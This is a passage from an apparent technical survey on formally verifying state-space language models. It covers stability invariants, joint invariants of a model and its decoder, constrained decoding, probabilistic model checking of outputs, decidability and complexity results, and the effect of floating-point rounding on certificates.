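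The ratio's advantage depends on how one obtains ρ. For softplus, the logarithm of the step size changes by no more than softplus's input does, so a bound on that input's change gives ρ directly. Deriving ρ from a bound on the difference between step sizes would again require a lower limit on the step size. The ratio is useful in proofs that must cover every input. For one known text, the step sizes are also known, and the two ways of measuring agree for small changes.

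For the released code, E becomes Gη + 3GM(e^ρ − 1), where M bounds B_t x_t/r, η bounds its change, and G is the value of Ψ at the largest possible rΔ. The third copy of M(e^ρ − 1) appears because the step size also changes the target in this version. The theorem does not cover Mamba-3, whose complex update is not a weighted average, or the delta rule, whose update is not diagonal.

### Lyapunov functions and passivity

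Control theorists usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a measure of the state's size that never increases when there is no input. If the measure is quadratic, the states below a given level form an ellipsoid, and a large enough ellipsoid is often an invariant under bounded inputs. The ball for the gated delta rule is the simplest case.

A selective layer needs one function that works for all its possible updates, because stable updates can combine into an unstable sequence. Suppose one update sends (x, y) to (2y, 0) and another sends it to (0, 2x). Repeating either one sets the state to zero in two steps, but alternating them multiplies a coordinate by 4 every two steps. Cao and colleagues give conditions for a common quadratic Lyapunov function for such systems in general, along with algorithms that compute the constants from trained weights. For Mamba itself, they prove more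 directly that bounded inputs give a bounded state, treating the selective scan as a single continuous-time system with fixed coefficients, sampled at irregular intervals. Alternating stable updates can't cause this instability in diagonal layers, because no coordinate feeds another.

Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, also assume one quadratic function for all gate values. They work in continuous time and study passivity, the property that a system never releases more energy than its inputs have supplied. For Mamba's discrete steps, they derive a matrix inequality that plays the same role and add a penalty for violating it to the training objective. The penalty makes violations less likely but does not rule them out, so a trained model still needs a separate check.

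In *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) prove that the largest Lyapunov exponent (the long-run average rate at which tiny differences grow) of Mamba's recurrence is never positive. Humphries and Midgley point out that the proof holds Δ_t, B_t and C_t (the weights for reading the state) at their original values. This keeps the first term in the equation for the gap between two runs but drops the third, which made the older bound grow with length. The result also allows an exponent of zero, in which case differences may never fade.

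## From reading text to generating it: closing the loop

The existing certificates for fixed-state models are reading certificates, meaning that they apply to models that read input from outside. One certificate by Xie and Alanwar covers texts of any length whose tokens come from a given set, but it proved nothing in their tests with sets of 8 or 64 tokens.

When a model generates text, each token it produces becomes its next input. This can make small differences in state matter more. If two runs differ slightly in state and that changes one token, their next inputs also differ, and the runs may have little in common from then on. But generation also helps the prover, because the state limits which tokens can come next, so many of the sequences that a reading certificate has to allow never occur.

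### Joint invariants

To use the limit, one needs a set I of states together with a set S of tokens. Let f(h, v) be the state that follows h when the model reads token v, and let D(h) be the set of tokens that the decoding rule can pick in state h. I and S form a joint invariant if they meet three conditions:

- Start: the state after the prompt lies in I.
- Choice: for every h in I, all tokens in D(h) are in S.
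- Closure: for every h in I and every v in S, f(h, v) is in I.

This definition applies the usual rule for inductive invariants to the model and its decoder together, and does not come from a paper. The choice condition assumes that the state is in I and the closure condition assumes that the token is in S, but the definition is not circular because the start condition puts the first state in I. The first token is then in S, so the second state is in I, and so on for as long as the model generates.

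*Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the closest published condition, for a recurrent network that reads its own samples. The paper calls a set of states forward-invariant if, from any state in the set, every sample the network can produce leads to a state that is also in the set. It assumes that such a set exists, on the grounds that bounded activations and clipping enforce this in practice, but does not compute one.

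Checking the choice condition is much like certifying a classifier, with the next token as the label. Under greedy decoding, a token F can never come next if some other token has a higher score at every state in I. When scores are linear in the state, so is the difference between two scores, and its smallest value over a box is easy to calculate. If the decoder samples from the k highest-scoring tokens, k other tokens must score higher than F. In deep models the scores also depend directly on the latest token, so for this check the state must include that token.

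### A generator with three tokens

Suppose a model's state is a single number h, which starts at 0. Its vocabulary is A, B and F, where F is the token we want to rule out. The model samples from the two tokens with the highest scores, and ties go to A.

| Token | State after reading it | Score | When the model can print it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5h + 0.1 | 0.6 | h ≤ 0.6 |
| B | 0.8h + 0.1 | 1 | always |
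| F | 0.2h + 0.8 | h | h > 0.6 |

Let I = [0, 0.5] and S = {A, B}. Token A maps I to [0.1, 0.35] and B maps it to [0.1, 0.5], so closure holds. The model can only pick A or B from states in I, because none of them is above 0.6. Starting from h = 0, it therefore never prints F, however long the text gets.

An analysis that allowed all three tokens at every step would need an interval closed under F as well. The smallest such interval containing 0 is [0, 1), which includes states above 0.6, so the analysis couldn't rule out F.

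The closure condition is sometimes stricter than necessary. Suppose we add a token G that maps h to h + 0.3, and that the model can print only if h < 0.2. From 0.5, G would lead to 0.8, so [0, 0.5] is not closed under G. But the model never prints G at 0.5, and we only need to check each token from the states where the model can print it. G maps [0, 0.2) to [0.3, 0.5), which is inside [0, 0.5], so the proof still works.

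In a real model, S will often be the whole vocabulary except for a few unwanted tokens. The set I must then be closed under nearly every token, so it may be almost as large as a set closed under all of them. Joint invariants should help most where the state strongly restricts what can come next, for example when a model writes in a rigid format.

### Conditions on the prompt

If the prompt is the single token F, generation starts from h = 0.8. The model can then print F again, and every further F brings h closer to 1. Successive B's lower h from 0.8 to 0.74, 0.692, 0.654, 0.623 and 0.598, so it takes five of them to rule out another F. A single A would be enough, but the model can't print A while h is above 0.6.

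The guarantee therefore needs a condition on the prompt. Since [0, 0.6] is also closed under A and B, the exact condition is that h is at most 0.6 after the model has read the prompt. For a known prompt, one can check this by running the model. An F leaves h below 1, whatever came before it, and either one A or eight B's then bring h below 0.6. The guarantee thus covers every prompt without an F, and every prompt whose last F has an A or at least eight B's after it.

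Reading certificates help with this step by bounding the state after every prompt in some class. If that bound lies inside I, the joint invariant covers everything the model writes afterwards.

In a conversation, text from outside keeps arriving after generation has begun. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...* (Pakniyat, 2026) describes a model with tools as a system that switches between generating tokens and waiting for a tool, whose output then becomes part of the text. An F in a tool's output affects the toy model just as an F in the prompt does. Rechecking the state after each insertion takes little computation but guarantees nothing in advance. That would require a set I that also contains every state an allowed insertion can lead to.

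### The effect of the decoding rule

In the toy model, full sampling, which never excludes a token, prints F with a probability of 27% when h = 0.5. Greedy decoding always prints B and never F, whatever the prompt, because h stays below 1.

Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. In the toy model, a threshold of 0.7 rules out F in the same states as sampling from the top two. With a threshold of 0.8, F becomes possible at h = 0.13, which the model passes after two tokens. Temperature also affects which tokens nucleus sampling allows. At a threshold of 0.7 and a temperature of 3, F becomes possible at h = 0.34, which takes six B's to reach. Greedy and top-k decoding allow the same tokens at every temperature, because dividing all scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

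With full sampling, we can still bound the probability that a token outside S appears. Suppose these tokens have a total probability of at most p at every state in I. The state stays in I until one of them appears, so the probability that one appears within n tokens is at most 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 10⁻⁶, this bound is 0.1% over a thousand tokens but 63% over a million. Keeping it below 1% over a million tokens requires a p of about 10⁻⁸. A single unwanted token meets this limit if its score is always at least 18.5 below the highest score.

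Pakniyat proves a counterpart for factual errors. If each new claim is wrong with probability at least α, given that all earlier ones were correct, then all M claims are correct with probability at most (1 − α)^M. With α = 0.1% and 1,000 claims, this upper bound is about 37%. Pakniyat takes α as given and leaves measuring it to future work.

### Texts that never end

A decoding rule that drops tokens can also drop the end token. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, prove that sampling from the full distribution ends with probability 1 if the state stays bounded, because the end token's probability then never falls below some positive constant. A bounded invariant set, combined with random sampling, therefore gives a liveness property. But the constant can be tiny. If the scores of 50,000 tokens can lie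 anywhere between −10 and 10, the guaranteed probability is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ per token, which allows an average length of up to about 24 trillion tokens.

Truncated decoding removes even this guarantee. Welleck and colleagues construct a small recurrent network that always ranks the end token last, so any decoding rule that drops at least the lowest-ranked token generates forever. In effect, the network's states and all tokens except the end token form a joint invariant, though the paper doesn't use the term.

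Something similar happened in networks they trained. They had the networks continue sentences from Wikipedia and counted the continuations that had not ended after 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. With greedy decoding, 12% of continuations from a simple tanh network and 1.5% from an LSTM had not ended. With full sampling, all of them ended. A model with a limited window that decodes greedily must eventually repeat itself if it doesn't stop. In GPT-2, an early transformer, 38% of greedy continuations reached a limit of 500 tokens.

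One of their remedies raises the end token's probability at every step. The probability of continuing is multiplied by at most 1 − ε with each token, so after about 0.69/ε tokens the end token has more than half the probability and greedy decoding must pick it. This takes about 693 tokens for ε = 0.001 and 6,931 for ε = 0.0001. In their experiments, every text ended within 1,500 tokens with ε = 0.001, but a few did not with ε = 0.0001. The remedy makes predictions worse, raising GPT-2's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 20.9 to 27.3.

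### Rules about sequences of tokens

Most rules about text concern sequences, such as a banned phrase, and a finite automaton can track whether the text follows them. The automaton reads each token as the model prints it, and its state records the relevant part of the earlier text, such as how many words of the phrase have appeared. The combined system has a state (h, q), where h is the model's state and q is the automaton's, and the invariant has a separate set I_q of model states for each q. From any h in I_q, every token that the model can print must lead to a model state in the set for the automaton's next state. If an automaton state marks a violation, its set must be empty.

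This can prove that the toy model never prints an A within five tokens of an F. The automaton counts the B's since the last F.

| B's since the last F | Interval for h | Tokens the model can print |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.8, 1) | B, F |
| 1 | [0.74, 0.9) | B, F |
| 2 | [0.692, 0.82) | B, F |
| 3 | [0.653, 0.756) | B, F |
| 4 | [0.622, 0.705) | B, F |
| 5 | [0.598, 0.664) | A, B, F |

Each B leads to the next row, and each F leads back to the top. The first five intervals lie entirely above 0.6, so the model can't print A in those situations. A single interval covering all situations would be [0, 1), which allows A, so the proof needs the automaton. The proof holds for every prompt, including prompts that end in F.

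Automata for real text must handle tokens that contain several characters. *PackMonitor* (2026), which restricts the names of software packages that a model can write, notes that one such token can correspond to several steps of the automaton. Size is also a difficulty, because an automaton for a long list of phrases may have thousands of states, and each needs its own enclosure of the model's state. For Qwen3.5-4B, with about 12.6 million numbers in its recurrent state, a thousand boxes would have about 12.6 billion intervals, in addition to any bounds on its attention cache. Finite automata also cannot check every rule. For example, checking that brackets match at every depth requires an unlimited counter.

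Rules about meaning are harder still, because nobody can write them down completely. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that whether code is secure is undecidable in general, so they define each property by a program that accepts or rejects a finished answer. Their privacy check looks for any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. An automaton could do the same. Their toxicity check is a neural classifier, so a joint invariant for it would have to cover both the classifier's calculations and the generator's. Even then, the proof would show only that the classifier never flags the generator's text as toxic, and the text could still be toxic if the classifier is wrong.

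### Enforcing the rule instead of proving it

A developer who controls the decoder can stop it from printing unwanted tokens. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes the usual method, called constrained decoding. Before the model samples each token, a program works out which tokens can validly come next and sets the probability of all others to zero. *PackMonitor* does this with an automaton built from an official list of package names, so the model can't write a package name that isn't on the list.

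The decoder then satisfies the choice condition by construction, whatever the model's state. Blocking F in the toy model rules it out after every prompt, without any analysis of the network. For rules that a program can check token by token, this is much easier than finding an invariant.

But the guarantee is only that the output follows the rule. *Decode-Time Grammars* notes that the guarantee does not cover termination or the semantic correctness of a generated program. Similarly, a model constrained by *PackMonitor* can still recommend a real package that is wrong for the job. Blocking tokens can also leave the model with no legal continuation. *Specification-Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by using symbolic reasoning at each step to ensure that some completion still satisfies the specification.

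Some tools enforce more demanding rules. *AGDecode* (2026) uses automatic solvers to enforce safety properties of C programs while the model writes them, though some tokens take a long time to check. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) translates rules about an agent's behavior over time into logic and reports that agents complied in all of its benchmark cases.

Other methods change the model's internal vectors. *BarrierSteer* (2026) steers them to stay inside a learned safe set during generation. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) adjust the first token's vector to keep a toxicity score a fixed distance below its limit, and prove that the resulting safe set is invariant. Their model treats progress through the network's layers as time and does not include sampling, and they state that their guarantees do not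 describe a deployed language model. Both methods rely on a controller to make the safe set invariant, whereas a joint invariant is a property of the unmodified model and its decoding rule.

Wadhwa and colleagues object that anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove such filters. A joint invariant for top-k decoding has the same weakness, since anyone with the weights can also switch to full sampling.

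### Checking a tree of continuations

Another method explores the possible texts instead of the model's internal state. Starting from a prompt, a program runs the model, creates a branch for each likely next token, and repeats this for every branch. The result is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with known probabilities. A probabilistic model checker can then calculate the exact probability of an event within the chain.

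*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (PCTL is a logic for statements about such probabilities) tested this on models with up to 7 billion parameters. At each step, the method keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold or their number reaches a limit, and sends the rest to a single end state. With the prompt "The player won because", a threshold of 80%, a limit of 15 tokens per step and a length of five tokens, the chain for Mistral-7B had about 255,000 states and took over 13 hours to build and check. The probability of text leaning toward male terms was 3.65%, compared with 0.30% for female terms. In another test, models were given the opening words of *Lolita*. Gemma-7B's continuation closely matched the original in 33% of cases, and the smaller Gemma-2B's in 6%.

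These figures are exact for the reduced chain but only lower bounds for the model. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep only 33%, and the limit on the number of tokens can reduce this further. Most of Mistral's possible answers may therefore be missing from the chain.

Spieker and colleagues count the missing probability as uncertainty. They built 37,554 chains for eight versions of their manufacturing planner, trained on between 1% and 70% of the data. The version trained on 15% got every test case right under greedy decoding, but 9.3% of its probability lay outside the complete plans in the chain. For the version trained on 70%, 2.6% lay outside, so the true probability of a complete, well-formed plan is between 97.4% and 100%.

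They also checked whether plans put shaping operations first and finishing operations last. The table shows the share of parts for which they could prove that the model follows this order with at least 90% probability.

| Training data used | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of parts | 0.4% | 25% | 58% | 71% | 97% | 100% |

The result depends on the sampling temperature. For the versions trained on 30% and 70%, the share stayed at 97% or more up to a temperature of 1.0 and dropped sharply at 1.3. The method can also find the most likely violation. In the version trained on 1%, this was a plan with a probability of 0.35% that began with grinding, a finishing operation. Greedy decoding would never produce this plan.

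A model that writes chemical formulas was harder to check. It had 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. Its chains had 13,150 states on average, compared with 16 to 18 for the well-trained planners. Each prompt took nearly nine minutes. For 110 of the 200 prompts, the chain contained no chemically valid molecule.

Wadhwa and colleagues' method scales better because it always expands the most probable unfinished answer first. It gives lower and upper bounds on the probability that an answer passes a check, and took about two minutes per prompt on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They tested 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, with answers of up to 32 tokens. For Llama-3.3-70B, they proved that the probability of passing was below 90% for 279 prompts and at least 90% for one. For Qwen3-4B, the counts were 54 and 142. A prompt that meets the 90% threshold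 can still produce toxic text up to one time in ten, so this result is far weaker than a proof that toxic text never occurs.

These methods quickly fail as answers get longer. If a model gives its top choice a probability of 90% at every step, even the most probable text has a probability below 0.1% after 66 tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues stop expanding at that level in this test, so every longer answer stays unresolved.

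For a fixed-state model, a joint invariant could resolve some of these branches. Once a branch reaches a state in I, none of its continuations can contain an unwanted token, so the program can stop exploring it. In the toy model with the prompt F, every branch either prints another F within five tokens or consists of five B's and ends at h = 0.598, after which F can never appear. The five B's have a probability of 6.2%, so the probability that the model prints another F is exactly one minus that, or 93.8%, over a text of any length. The calculation needs a tree only five tokens deep. No joint invariant for a trained language model appears to have been published, so nobody knows yet how often real branches would reach one.

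## What can be decided in principle, and how precision changes it

A search for an invariant may fail because the search wasn't good enough or because no algorithm could settle the question. For state-space models, whether an algorithm can answer every safety question depends on how precisely the models store their numbers. No such algorithm exists if the numbers are exact. One does exist if each number has a fixed number of bits, but it can take far too long to run.

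### Safety questions as satisfiability

Alsmann and Lange consider models that read a text and either accept or reject it. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a given model accepts any text, of any length. We can turn a safety question into a satisfiability problem by looking for a violation. Suppose a filter should reject every text that contains a symbol from a list of suspicious symbols. We add a channel that records whether such a symbol has appeared, and change the output so that the new model accepts exactly the texts that contain a suspicious symbol and that the filter accepts. The filter is safe exactly when the new model accepts nothing.

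For text generation, we can say a model accepts a text if greedy decoding would print the unwanted token F next. If the model accepts nothing, no prompt can lead it to print F. This condition is strict because it covers every possible text, including those the model would never write.

### A two-counter machine in the state

A two-counter machine, or Minsky machine, is a program with finitely many lines and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each step adds one to a counter, subtracts one from it, or checks that it is zero, and then goes to another line. Such machines can compute anything an ordinary computer can. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever reaches its final line.

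Alsmann and Lange turn any such machine into a three-layer state-space model that reads logs of the machine's run. Each token in a log names an action and the line that follows it. Layer 1 tracks the two counters by adding 1, −1 or 0 at each token. Layer 2 recovers the previous line and checks that the program allows the step and that the counters fit it, for example that a counter is zero when the log records it as zero. Layer 3 adds up the errors. The model accepts a log if there are no errors and the last token names the final line. It therefore accepts at least one text exactly when the machine reaches its final line. An algorithm for satisfiability would then decide whether any such machine reaches its final line, which no algorithm can do.

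Layer 2 stores the previous token with the update h ← h/4 + x, where x is 0 or 1. If the current x is 0, h lies between 0 and 1/12 when the previous x was 0, and between 1/4 and 1/3 when it was 1. If the current x is 1, both ranges move up by 1. The four ranges don't overlap, so a small feed-forward network can recover the previous value.

The construction does not need exact numbers. After n tokens each counter is at most n, so it fits in about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for a million tokens. Satisfiability therefore stays undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

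However, the counters need a gate of exactly 1. Mamba's decay is always below 1 before rounding, and its state stays in a fixed interval by the weighted-average argument. The theorem rules out an algorithm for Alsmann and Lange's general class of models, but one might still exist for Mamba's narrower form.

A small change to the construction, which is not in the paper, gives a result about generation. The counters determine the machine's next step, so the model can compute that step and give its token the highest score. Greedy decoding then prints the machine's run, including the final line, F, exactly when the machine reaches it. With exact numbers, therefore, no algorithm can decide for every model and prompt whether greedy decoding ever prints F, even though it can produce only one text in each case.

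### What a fixed number of bits changes

Suppose a model has L layers with d numbers each and stores every number in b bits. Its state then has Ldb bits and at most 2^(Ldb) possible values. If the model accepts a text with more than 2^(Ldb) tokens, some state must occur twice. We can cut the tokens between the two occurrences, and the model still accepts because it continues from the same state. Repeating this shortens the text until no state occurs twice.

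This pigeonhole argument shows that if a model accepts any text at all, it accepts one of at most 2^(2Ldb) tokens. The exponent has a factor of 2 because Alsmann and Lange compare each layer's input as well as its state. For one layer of two numbers with 3 bits each, the bound is 2^12, or 4,096 tokens.

An algorithm can then search all texts up to this length. It guesses one token at a time, updates the state, and keeps only the state and a count of the tokens so far, which together take about 2Ldb bits. This puts the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the problem and no limit on time. Savitch's theorem shows that the same search can be done without guessing, using at most the square of that memory. The argument depends on the fixed size of the state. A transformer searched in the same way would need a cache entry for every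 token, and the text can be exponentially long.

Alsmann and Lange also prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for diagonal selective models, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. To show that it is this hard, they encode formulas of linear temporal logic, because deciding whether some finite text satisfies such a formula is also PSPACE-complete. For each formula, they build a model that accepts exactly the reversals of the texts that satisfy it, using one or two layers for each part of the formula.

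Reading backward turns statements about the future into statements about the past. "P holds at the next token" becomes a question about the previous token, which the update h ← h/4 + x answers. "P holds until Q does" becomes

r_t = p_t r_{t−1} + q_t,

where p_t and q_t are 1 if P and Q hold at the current token and 0 otherwise. A token at which Q holds sets r above zero, and r stays there for as long as P holds. The gate p_t depends on the input, so this step needs a selective layer.

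Six bits per number are enough for any formula, because the layers only have to distinguish a few small fractions. In the printed version, however, r grows by 1 at every token where both P and Q hold, and the layer caps its output at 1 but not its state. With six bits, this works if an overflowing number stays at its maximum, but not if it wraps around to zero. Setting the gate to zero whenever Q holds prevents the overflow, since r is then always 0 or 1.

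For time-invariant models, where no gate depends on the input, Alsmann and Lange prove only that the problem is in PSPACE and, if the number of bits is part of the problem, NP-hard. They leave open whether selectivity makes verification harder.

Limiting the length of the text also makes the problem decidable, even with exact numbers. If the problem statement gives the limit in unary, as a row of n marks, the problem is NP-complete. A text of n tokens is then no longer than the problem statement, and one can check a proposed text by running the model on it. Alsmann and Lange prove hardness by reduction from the problem of choosing columns of a matrix that add up to a given vector. Token i adds column i to the state, and further channels check that no token occurs twice. If the limit is in binary, the text can be exponentially longer than the problem statement, since a limit of a million takes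 only 20 digits. The problem is then PSPACE-hard for diagonal models.

### Transformers

Two larger classes appear in the results for transformers. NEXPTIME is like NP except that the solution to be checked can be exponentially long, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory.

| Setting | Diagonal state-space models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact numbers | undecidable | undecidable if attention averages |
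| Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | undecidable | undecidable if attention averages |
| Fixed number of bits | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-hard or EXPSPACE-complete, depending on the model |
| Length limit in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Length limit in binary | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME | NEXPTIME-complete |

Most of the transformer results come from Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange's *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024). Their undecidability proof uses attention that averages the highest-scoring positions and a detailed encoding of each token's position. At fixed precision, they prove that satisfiability is decidable but NEXPTIME-hard if the position encoding can be arbitrary. If the encoding is periodic, the problem is in NEXPTIME.

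*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with unique-hard attention, which copies the vector of a single highest-scoring position. In the paper's construction, the text is a table with 2^N columns, written row by row, and each entry has an N-bit address. Attention finds the latest earlier entry with the same address, which is the one directly above. A small transformer can therefore check each row against the previous one, and the rows can represent a computer's memory at successive steps. A fixed-state model would have to store a whole row of 2^N entries to do the same.

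The construction works only if attention picks the latest token when earlier tokens tie for the highest score. If attention always picks the earliest, the problem is in NEXPTIME. Unique-hard attention also keeps the problem decidable with exact fractions, because copying never creates numbers with many digits.

Averaging does create such numbers. Bergsträßer and colleagues point to a newer undecidability result for softmax attention by Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*. The transformers in that result have two attention layers and no information about word order, but they can count tokens and compare polynomials in the counts. One could accept a text exactly when x² − 2y² = 1, where x is the number of a's and y the number of b's, so it would accept a text with three a's and two b's. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation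 has a whole-number solution, so none can decide whether an arbitrary transformer of this kind accepts at least one text.

Questions about what transformers write are also undecidable in general. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) reports that a transformer allowed unlimited intermediate text can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves this for softmax attention. With enough precision, deciding whether such a model ever prints F is therefore as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

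### Is the gap an advantage of fixed state?

At fixed precision, the gap between PSPACE and EXPSPACE is real, since some problems provably need exponential memory. But the models in the table are not close counterparts. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) notes that results on transformers depend on precision, masking, position encodings and the type of attention. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange study encoders, while a text generator uses only earlier tokens. Bergsträßer and colleagues do cover transformers with this restriction, but their attention copies one vector, while deployed models average with softmax. For state-space models, Alsmann and Lange allow gates that Mamba can't produce exactly.

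The gap is also measured between models of the same size, which may not be able to perform the same task. For each n, Bergsträßer and colleagues give a transformer of size polynomial in n whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) tokens. A recurrent network with B bits of state behaves like a finite automaton with 2^B states, so if it accepts any text, it accepts one with fewer than 2^B tokens. An equivalent recurrent network therefore needs at least 2^n bits of state, which is over a billion for n = 30. Searching that network takes memory polynomial in its size, and so exponential in n, just as searching the transformer does.

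For these languages, fixed state brings no saving. It may still bring one for the languages that matter in practice, and Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the evidence on whether training finds such compact transformers as mixed. The advantage is clearest when a recurrent model already performs the task, because its fixed state limits what a verifier must consider. Hybrids don't generally share this advantage, because a class of hybrids that includes these transformers as special cases is at least as hard to verify as the transformers themselves.

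### Repetition and the number of states

At fixed precision, a purely recurrent model under greedy decoding must either stop or eventually repeat itself. The state and the latest token determine the next state and the next token. If the two together have N bits, there are at most 2^N combinations, so unless the model stops first, some combination recurs within 2^N steps and the model repeats the same passage forever. This requires that the arithmetic is deterministic, the decoder always breaks ties the same way, and no new text arrives from outside. With random sampling, the model can continue differently each time it returns to a state.

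Some transformers must eventually repeat themselves under greedy decoding, even though their cache keeps growing. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that every transformer of the kind they study has an equivalent finite automaton, though it can be doubly exponentially large. Combining the automata for all possible next tokens gives a single automaton that predicts every greedy choice, which forces the repetition. A fixed state lowers the upper bound on the time before repetition from doubly to singly exponential.

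Even the lower limit is far beyond any real text. The recurrent state of Qwen3.5-4B holds 12.6 million numbers, which take up about 2 × 10^8 bits at 16 bits each. The state therefore has about 2^(2×10^8) possible values, a number with about 60 million digits, and no computer can go through them one by one. PSPACE membership doesn't help much, since a search that uses the square of the state's 2 × 10^8 bits would need about 5 petabytes of memory and could still take an astronomical time.

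A verifier therefore needs an abstract domain such as boxes, so that one step of interval arithmetic can cover a vast number of these states at once.

### What undecidability leaves possible

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange point out that an undecidable problem can still have sound methods that sometimes give no answer. For example, the weighted-average invariant holds for every Mamba channel with bounded targets, however hard the general problem is.

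With exact numbers, for any form of invariant that a computer can check, some safe models have no invariant of that form. If every safe model had one, a program could decide satisfiability by alternating between trying texts and trying candidate invariants. It would eventually find an accepted text if the model was unsafe, or an invariant if it was safe. But satisfiability is undecidable with exact numbers. The reachable set of a safe model is always an invariant, but for some models it can't be described in a form that the computer can check.

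At fixed precision, the reachable set is finite, so every safe model has a checkable invariant, but its description may be enormous. A box has a short description, and interval arithmetic can check it in time polynomial in the size of the model. If every safe model had an invariant this short and easy to check, NP would equal PSPACE, which complexity theorists generally don't expect. Therefore, some small, safe models probably have no such invariant, even when all their numbers have only six bits.

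These results apply to the hardest models in a class. Training may produce much easier ones, and the proofs do not show how often a search on trained models will succeed. Alsmann and Lange suggest translating the problem for existing automatic solvers or developing incomplete procedures.

### Rounding in the verifier and in the model

Most certificates in this field are proofs about real numbers, but computers round their results. Rounding affects both the program that computes the certificate and the model itself, and the two need different remedies.

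A verifier can account for its own rounding by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, which is called outward rounding. With three decimal places, for example, it would enclose 1/3 in [0.333, 0.334]. Xie and Alanwar rechecked most of their certificates this way. They used measurements to choose the accuracy they assumed for the library that computes functions such as the exponential. None of the results changed for the models they had trained to be easier to certify. They did not recheck the bounds they had computed with disks and zonotopes.

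Outward rounding makes the calculation correct for a model that computes with real numbers, but the deployed model also rounds at each step. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates do not cover a model running in 32-bit arithmetic, and they cite work showing that rounding alone can invalidate real-number certificates.

For a Mamba channel, one can include the model's rounding in the invariant. Suppose each step of the weighted average has a rounding error of at most e, the targets lie in [−M, M], and the decay never exceeds a_max < 1. If |h| ≤ R, the next state has size at most aR + (1 − a)M + e. This is at most R for every allowed decay a if

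R ≥ M + e/(1 − a_max).

In the model that Humphries and Midgley trained with restricted step sizes, 1/(1 − a_max) is about 1,100. They calculate that rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic add up to at most about 0.0002M in one run. Widening the invariant by 0.02% is therefore enough to cover these errors.

The same errors matter much more for a certificate about tiny input changes. For changes of one millionth, Humphries and Midgley found that the combined rounding errors of two runs exceeded the certified difference between their states in 49% of the channels in one block and 61% in the other. The bound then needs an added rounding term, which would make up most of the bound in those channels.

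The formula for R fails when a decay rounds to exactly 1. Just below 1, the 16-bit format bfloat16 can only represent multiples of 1/256, so a decay of 0.9991 rounds up to 1. Humphries and Midgley found that this happens to the slowest decays in their model with restricted step sizes. In their softplus model, it can happen even in 32-bit arithmetic. The update is then no longer a weighted average. Suppose a program stores this decay in bfloat16 but computes the writes and the state in 32 bits. With a constant target of M, each token adds about 0.0009M and none of the state decays. The state passes M, the bound proved for real-number arithmetic, after about 1,100 tokens and reaches roughly 9M after 10,000.

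### The order of the calculation

Any sequence of steps in a recurrent layer reduces to one multiplication and one addition, so a graphics processor can compute the recurrence in parallel. It does this with a scan, which combines pairs of neighboring steps, then pairs of pairs, and so on. With real numbers, every grouping gives the same result.

With floating-point numbers, the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A program that reads the prompt in parallel and then generates one token at a time may therefore reach a slightly different state than a program that does everything step by step. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this difference can change which one greedy decoding picks, which can then change the rest of the text.

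Bergsträßer and colleagues state their fixed-precision results for one deterministic order of evaluation. The repetition argument depends on the same condition. An invariant can avoid this condition if its error term covers every grouping the program might use, but a larger error term makes the invariant wider.

### What proof assistants have checked

Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Humphries and Midgley used it to check the formula for Mamba's exact update, the weighted-average invariant, the limit on each number after layer normalization, and part of their bound for the projection that follows. They did not use it for the ratio lemma or their main theorem about the gap between two runs. They computed M for a trained model with a Python program that they tested but did not verify. The Isabelle proofs therefore guarantee that the invariant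 argument is valid, but not that the reported numbers are right.

LeanDojo's *State-space model proofs* uses the proof assistant Lean to prove two other properties of Mamba-style layers. Combining steps in a scan gives the same result as running them from left to right, and adding tokens at the end of a text never changes earlier outputs. The scan result applies to the mathematical recurrence, which defines what efficient implementations should compute but leaves them free to use any schedule.

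These proofs are part of a larger framework that George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) describe in *TorchLean*. Developers usually train a model in one program, export it to another format and give the exported version to a verifier. Each conversion can change the model slightly, for example in how it pads short inputs, so the certificate may not apply to the computation that runs. TorchLean uses a single definition of the network throughout. It can interpret this definition with real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals, and it checks certificates from outside tools against it.

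The framework also supports fast code for graphics processors, including scans for selective layers, but George and colleagues treat this code as an outside component that Lean has not verified. Anyone relying on a certificate for a model running on such a processor still has to assume that the fast code matches the definition.

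## What verifiability costs in memory, accuracy and scale

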